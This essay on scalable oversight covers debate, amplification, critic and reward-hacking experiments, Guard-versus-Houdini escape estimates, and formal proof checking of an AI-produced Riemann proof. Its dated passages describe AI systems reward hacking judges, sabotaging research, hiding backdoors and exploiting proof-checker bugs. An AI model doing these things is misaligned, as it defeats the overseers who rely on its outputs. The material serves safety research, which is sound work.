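The grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's concepts because those concepts were only slightly beyond what they already knew. Some philosophers think that humans can never grasp certain concepts. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to anything that its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why the human brain, which also evolved, should be free of such limits, and he argues that people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. An AI that forms concepts in other ways might understand things that people cannot.

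Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) questions whether the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes sense. An observer has evidence that a creature has beliefs only if they can interpret what it says and does, which requires assuming that most of its beliefs are true by the observer's own standards. Even a disagreement about whether a boat is a yawl or a ketch is recognizable only if both sides agree about much else, such as what a sail is. If an observer could not interpret anything a creature did, they would have no reason to say that it had concepts.

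In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objects that people whose minds never developed beyond the age of nine could use Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lies beyond their understanding, and they would be wrong. People can also recognize an AI's competence without interpreting its thoughts. For example, they can see that AlphaZero wins without being able to say what it believes about a position. Davidson's argument is more persuasive against the possibility of a mind that shares nothing with people than against the possibility of one that shares most human concepts and has some extra ones. Those extra concepts could still put an overseer in danger.

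The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding has no permanent limits, because people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument comes from computer science. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can carry out the same steps. On this view, an AI could be faster than people and remember more, but people could make up for this with computers and notebooks. The dog that Vinge imagined thinking for a thousand years would fail because dogs are not universal explainers.

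However, a person can carry out a program's steps without understanding it. Deutsch can reply that understanding is also a kind of computation, so a universal computer can do that too. But a person may be unable to hold enough of an explanation in mind at once to understand it, even with all of it written down. Nobody knows whether people can always break a large explanation into parts small enough to grasp.

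### Understanding in time

Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand everything in principle, but overseers face a deadline either way. Being able to understand an AI's plan after 40 years of study does not help someone who has to approve it by Friday.

Christiano and colleagues compare studying a network's model of the world to receiving the code of a computer simulation that humanity lives in. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules on their own. With the code, they might recognize within a few years which parts correspond to chairs and people. That would be fast for science but too slow for a company that releases a new model every few months.

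Whether explaining a network takes much more computing power than training it therefore matters more in practice than any absolute limit. ARC's plan assumes that a computer can find an explanation with about as much computing power as training took. A company would then pay about twice as much for a model that comes with an explanation. *Returning to ARC* gives a less than even chance that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it. Even if ARC is right, the explanation may be as long as the network and just as unreadable, so people would have to trust the algorithm that uses it.

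## Judging answers one could not have produced

An overseer who cannot follow an AI system's thinking may still be able to check its answers, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a host is choosing among 40 people to invite and has 150 conditions to meet, such as "invite Ann or invite Ben or leave out Cleo". There are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible guest lists. For every known method of finding a list that meets all the conditions, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of people. But if an AI proposes a list, the host can check it by reading through the conditions once.

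In computer science, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time if it also gets suitable evidence, such as a proposed solution. Computer scientists widely believe that NP is larger than P. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to training an AI on human demonstrations and NP to training it on human judgments of what it does. People can show a system how to label a picture, for example. They can't show an oddly built robot how to do a backflip, but they can tell whether it has done one.

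Even the party puzzle becomes hard to check if the AI says no guest list works, because there is then no list to check. Real plans are usually harder to check than puzzles, since their results may take years to appear. Someone reading a research proposal has to guess what the experiments will show, which is what the researchers want to find out.

Current AI training has a similar divide. Computers can often check mathematics and code. But as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, creative writing and long agent tasks may have several good outcomes, and how good each one is can depend on context or on what happens much later.

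### Splitting a judgement into parts

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers judge stronger systems reliably, usually with AI help. Several divide a task that is too big for the overseers into parts they can handle.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gets answers to them from copies of an AI, and combines those into an answer to the original question. The AI then trains to give the combined answer on its own. The person and several copies together do somewhat better than one copy alone, so the AI always has something better to imitate, and the process can repeat.

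At first the AI's answers are random, so the person can answer only what they could have answered alone. Once the AI has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the AI then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the AI eventually approximates the work of a large team. With five subquestions per question and ten levels of splitting, the lowest level of that team would have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, members.

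The researchers tested the method on five toy tasks. In one, the AI saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would be after up to 64 shuffles. To find its position after 64 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 32, then where an item starting there would be after 32 more.

The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program that could already split each task took the person's place, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could split up something like an economic policy.

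*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modeling, which splits up the evaluation instead of the work. In ordinary reward modeling, one network learns to predict how people would rate an AI's behavior, and reinforcement learning uses its predictions as scores. In the recursive version, people train AI assistants this way, then use their help to rate a more capable AI.

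Suppose the more capable AI writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people far too long. One assistant can summarize the plot, another can check the grammar, and a third can describe how the characters develop. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and people can judge how well the assistants do it.

This works only if the assistants cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending makes sense, training won't discourage a bad ending. One AI could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions, but the second might also miss something.

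Mistakes might also add up from one level to the next. In a hypothetical chain of ten levels, where each level judges correctly 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole chain would be right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether training could instead make the levels correct each other's mistakes.

### How debate works

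In amplification, independent copies of an AI answer the subquestions. In debate, two AI systems with opposing interests decide which parts of a question the judge needs to look at. Irving and colleagues describe the basic version as a game:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question and each state an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
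4. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each side more likely to win.

After training, users can take Alice's answer without holding a debate. Neither side has to lie during training, because both may choose the same answer.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to weigh every fact about beaches and temperatures, because each debater raises the strongest objection to the other's case. Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, both sides do best by being honest.

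A dispute about a long calculation shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. Alice states the intermediate result after step 512. If Bob accepts it, the mistake must come later, and if he rejects it, the mistake must come earlier. Alice then states the result in the middle of the disputed half, and they continue in the same way.

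Each round halves the disputed stretch, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one. If the mistake is at step 700, the stretch shrinks to steps 513–1,024, then 513–768, and so on until only step 700 is left. Alice and Bob agree on the numbers that go into that step but not on the number that comes out, so the judge can do the step and see who is right. A million steps would take about twenty rounds.

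A judge can also check a count this way. If Alice says that there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion, she also has to say how many are in each half of that range. Bob names the half with the wrong count, they split that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing over one number. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and check whether that one number is prime.

### What the complexity result promises

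Irving and colleagues state the power of debate as a theorem. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 if it sides with Alice. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a statement x she can make such that, whatever statement y Bob replies with, the judge sides with her. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every".

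A judge working alone can answer the questions in P. A judge who checks one system's evidence can answer those in NP. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in games such as Go when the number of moves is capped.

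The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally, which could require unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies the right rule without error. Debaters must also be unable to lie about the evidence they reveal, since nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that the judge never sees. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI to solve everything in PSPACE.

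"AI Safety via Debate" cites the Go and chess programs that became superhuman by playing against themselves as a somewhat encouraging sign for training debaters the same way. But KataGo also learned through self-play and still had a weakness that amateurs could exploit, so self-play doesn't guarantee nearly optimal play.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed the assumption about computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. But debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

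Human judges add another difficulty because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, valid or not. Irving and colleagues suggest that debate works well when judges are above some threshold of ability, but they don't know whether people are above it. They propose using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

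The halving method works only if Bob can tell which half contains the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in debates with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In the summary read aloud in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, Barnes and Christiano say that they have no fix for such obfuscated arguments and that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

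Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. An honest opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false but not know which step is wrong. If they choose a step at random, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. The judge can't just believe them when they say there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument.

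For example, suppose Alice says that the product of two primes, each about 300 digits long, is itself prime. Bob can show that it isn't by running the Miller–Rabin test, which detects numbers that are not prime without finding their factors. But in a debate that works by splitting claims, Alice can divide the numbers between 1 and the product into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false. To say which, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method does that in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Alice can't find a factor either, but she can make the claims without knowing which are false.

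The judge could settle this dispute by accepting the Miller–Rabin test, but a debater arguing about a drug or a business plan may have no such test to offer.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim for which she considers Bob's estimate too high or too low, and splits it further. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check.

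In that round, Alice's reward is s × (v − p), where p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if Alice said p was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In a simplified example, suppose one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false, neither side can tell which, and Bob gives each a probability of 0.999. If Alice picks one and says Bob's number is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says the number is too high. Alice gets a separate reward at the start, which rises with the probability Bob gives her main answer. Since Bob is sure one of the claims is false, he can give a very low probability to an answer that depends on all of them, and Alice then gets almost no reward.

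A dishonest Bob might try the same thing against a sound argument by giving true claims low probabilities. An honest Alice can then say that a probability is too low and keep debating that claim until it reaches the human judge. Rewards grow from round to round, so she gains more when Bob's error is exposed than she lost earlier.

This protection covers only honest arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

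An argument in which all 1,000 steps must hold is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail. This makes ρ at least 1,000. The method therefore suits conclusions resting on many independent pieces of evidence better than long chains of deduction. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but makes the method less useful.

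The guarantees are also weaker in practice than they sound. An honest Alice's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, which could be hard to distinguish from noise during training. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims at a time and about a billion for ten, so Alice can't present all 1,000 claims at once.

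In the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues correct an error in their main theorem caused by their original definition of stability. The paper proves that good strategies exist under its conditions but doesn't test the method on language models.

### Whether debaters can learn to win honestly

A theorem about optimal play doesn't show that training will produce it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that debate research should center on learning. They also doubt that AI's main advantage over people will be raw computing power. AlphaFold, for example, succeeds at predicting protein shapes because it has learned regularities in nature, and debate theory usually leaves out this kind of learning.

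In the model, two debaters face a series of questions without knowing the judge's rule. After each debate they see only the verdict, and they never find out whether their answer was true. A question counts as a mistake if their proposed answer is false.

Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time forever, even though each follows a strategy that is optimal by a reasonable measure. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in the same case, because they can choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from each verdict. This shows that opposition isn't always the best way to learn. But developers can't rely on two untrusted systems to cooperate in finding the truth, because debate is supposed to produce that kind of honesty.

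Their result about judging errors is more worrying. Suppose cooperating debaters with a perfect judge would make at most d mistakes before learning the right answers. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then on some problems the number of mistakes they make is proportional to k × d. When an AI learns from ordinary labeled examples, its mistake rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may stay several times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts. These are worst cases built for the proofs, so they don't show how often real training would go this badly, but they make it important to measure how often real judges are wrong.

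### Early experiments

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge, as a substitute for greater intelligence. The judge was a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random ones. Two debaters then saw the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance, which supports the rule that debaters must commit to their answers.

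Later researchers used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes this work. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges more than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the story, so some of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful passages. Quoting helps when the judge lacks information, but not necessarily when the reasoning is difficult.

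Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than consultancy, but by a smaller margin than in the hidden-story experiments. When debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently help judges more than letting them answer the question alone.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues asked when debate helps a judge who can already see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution to a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the proposer defend its solution, without a critic.

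Judges' scores depended on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many points the critic added to the judge's score.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
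| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two smallest differences could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, so the wording of the instructions matters a good deal.

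A large gap in problem-solving ability did not guarantee a benefit. The third pairing had a larger gap than the first but gained nothing. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. With only five pairings, this explanation is a well-supported guess, but it gives developers two things to test before they rely on a critic.

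Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference, so for these tasks a single critique worked as well as a debate and used fewer resources. Earlier studies had also found that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes describe flaws that aren't there.

### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests with people, with 507 participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main debate condition, participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half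 the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

The share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate consultancy condition, where participants questioned one AI that argued for a single answer, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but part of it may not reflect better judgement. These participants began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them unsure could have raised their score. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points. A larger pool, which also includes participants who went on to discuss the debate in groups, was right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate. This is better evidence that debate moved people towards the truth and not just away from their first opinion.

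Combining judges helped. Group votes weighted by participants' confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. In the larger pool, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. An overseer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to send to someone else, though about a quarter of the confident answers were wrong.

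The researchers ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, a significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

The title's contrast between people and AI needs some care, because most of the commercial models could already answer more than 80% of the questions correctly, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. Even so, the results are a reason to test each AI judge separately before using it in place of a person.

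### Training with debate

Using debate to train a model is a different test from judging finished debates, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning with an AI as the judge (RLAIF).

The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favored the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but did not use them in training.

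In the baseline, the model's scores kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6% in the baseline, and stayed near that level. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the later stability more important. On tasks with no known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

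A second round of argument, in which the author replied to the critic, made no difference with the normal judge. It kept both the judge and the model more accurate only when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique usually provides most of the benefit.

The critic also needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think training will teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose, but so did the critic's exploitation of the judge.

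Another of their tests bears on the hope that truth has an advantage. The researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to recognize correct solutions well.

The experiment has two further limits. First, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone, so the capability gap was modest. Second, the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a flawed solution can still end with the right number. A judge that found a flaw might therefore still have to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the advantage of checking a solution over finding one.

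Better judging would be only part of a case that an AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. To argue that debate training prevents this, the company would have to show that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once deployed, and that its work can tolerate occasional errors. The mathematics experiment is mainly relevant to the first two points. It measured whether final answers were correct, which is not the same as honesty, and it did not study the model after deployment.

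### Chains of overseers

If people can oversee an AI slightly stronger than themselves, they might use it to oversee an even stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well such a chain would work. They had language models play games in which a weaker "Guard" tries to stop a stronger "Houdini", and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general capability.

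Models below some level of general capability were too weak to play a game properly, so small improvements didn't affect their ratings. Above that level, ratings rose steadily with general capability until the models had mastered the game and further capability no longer helped.

The researchers used these curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 Elo points above the weakest overseer in general capability.

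| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Expose a false claim to a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a dangerous military escalation | 9.4% |

Adding intermediate overseers makes each gap smaller but gives the chain more places to fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Guard has an advantage worth 400 Elo points against a Houdini of equal general capability, perhaps because finding a trick in this game is easier than hiding one. By the Elo formula, a Guard facing a system 400 points more capable then wins half the time. With one overseer in between, each Guard faces a gap of 200 points and wins 76% of the time, so both win about 58% of the time if the results are independent. With three in between, each Guard faces a gap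 of 100 points and wins 85% of the time, but all four win only 52% of the time. One intermediate overseer is therefore better than none or three in this example. If Guards had no such advantage, every extra overseer would make the chain less reliable.

Engels and colleagues derive the best number of levels from the shape of each game's curve. Longer chains help most in games where extra capability greatly improves the Guard's play, such as the debate game.

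These figures are estimates from particular games and the models available in 2025. Training could make Guards better, and a company could use several kinds of oversight at once, so the table doesn't give the chance that a real system would escape control. But even at the best rate in the table, oversight fails almost half the time. In the debate game, a chain of oversight with two such gaps would succeed about 27% of the time if the second were no harder than the first. Engels and colleagues found that success rates fall further as the overseen systems get stronger.

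## What formal proof can and cannot guarantee

Every overseer in a chain can make mistakes, and so can a judge who listens to a debate. Some answers allow a stricter check. If an AI supplies a proof in which every step follows a fixed rule, a computer can check each step, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the sum

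ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that the real part of s is ½ wherever else the function is zero. If true, it would limit the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes. For primes below a billion, the limit is about 26,000, and the actual error is 1,701.

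On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge had the idea of adapting an argument that settles a simpler, related problem. Claude did much of the technical work, some of it in fields that Alpöge had not mastered. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and no readable paper came with it. Alpöge said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

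The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version that proves exactly the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

### What a proof checker does

Human proofs leave a lot out. A mathematician might write in a textbook that n² is even "and so n is even", and trust the reader to see why. In Lean, the mathematician has to name an earlier theorem that justifies the step and show that n meets its conditions. The checker then compares the theorem's conclusion with the statement the step needs, symbol by symbol. This takes no insight into the subject, and the checker rejects the whole proof if one step does not fit.

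The earlier theorems mostly come from Mathlib, a shared library that people have built up since 2017. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The theorems rest on a few axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, does the final checking. Other people have written separate checkers, so a mistake in one program doesn't necessarily let a false proof through.

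This kind of checking is fast even when the proof is far too long to read. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker, nanoda, accepted all of the original Riemann proof in under 28 minutes.

### What people still have to check

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

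1. Does the formal statement mean what people take it to mean?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean gets through every file without an error?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in the checker?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but a person has to read the statement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

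That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally restricts a theorem to natural numbers below zero. There are none, so any claim about all of them is true, and a computer will certify a proof from which people learn nothing.

Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The AI company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers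 in October 2026, 290 of the theorems had Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Its formal statement was in Mathlib well before the proof, as Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts in number theory and in Lean had examined it. To answer the third question, volunteers put that statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein also checked which axioms the code used and found only Lean's three standard ones.

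### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Under this conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The same gap allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

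De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, a second checker that should have caught it, by using an unrelated bug there. The nanoda bug had been fixed by the time somebody reported the kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after the report. The episode suggests that independent programs may not fail independently when something capable is looking for flaws in all of them.

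An AI told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug in the proof checker than to find a proof. Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) has not seen an AI do this to Lean without being asked, but thought the risk was reason enough to build a better checker. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. It was ready in time for the Riemann proof.

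Even con-leche's guarantee assumes that a version of set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, contains no contradiction. It also relies on Lean's ordinary kernel, which checked it, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. Breitner therefore translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

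The short version of the Riemann proof passed con-leche, its Rust translation and four other checkers in a run of about five hours. The theorem is now as well supported as almost anything people believe, because it could be false only if experts had misread a statement they had studied for years or if several very different programs shared a flaw.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

People were certain that the theorem was true long before they understood why. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

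Rubinstein has begun writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and by November 22 it had 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 claims in the language of classical number theory. The guide does not prove any of the 13 claims, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for them.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to understand a proof and pass it on. A traditional proof lets a mathematician check a result without taking anyone's word for it. People who believe the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted a proof of it are still relying on testimony, even though it comes from a computer.

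This is a fair account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Reading is not a very reliable check either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, but people using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

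An overseer needs to understand a proof to apply its idea elsewhere, but not to know whether the answer is right. The overseer also can't assume that a plain-language explanation matches the proof the computer checked. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that the accompanying Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

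### Why no program can detect all harmful programs

Besides proofs of mathematical theorems, overseers would like proofs about AI systems themselves, such as a proof that a system will never cause a catastrophe. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that no general method can provide such proofs.

The argument builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will finish, and then does the opposite.

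Suppose somebody has a perfect harm detector, which always correctly determines whether a program will harm people. To find out whether a harmless calculation Q ever finishes, they could write a program that runs Q and then does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly when Q finishes, so running the detector on it would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there can be no perfect harm detector.

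Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, generalizes the point. It covers any property of what a program computes, rather than how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The Riemann hypothesis gives a vivid example. Let Hₙ be 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most

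Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln Hₙ.

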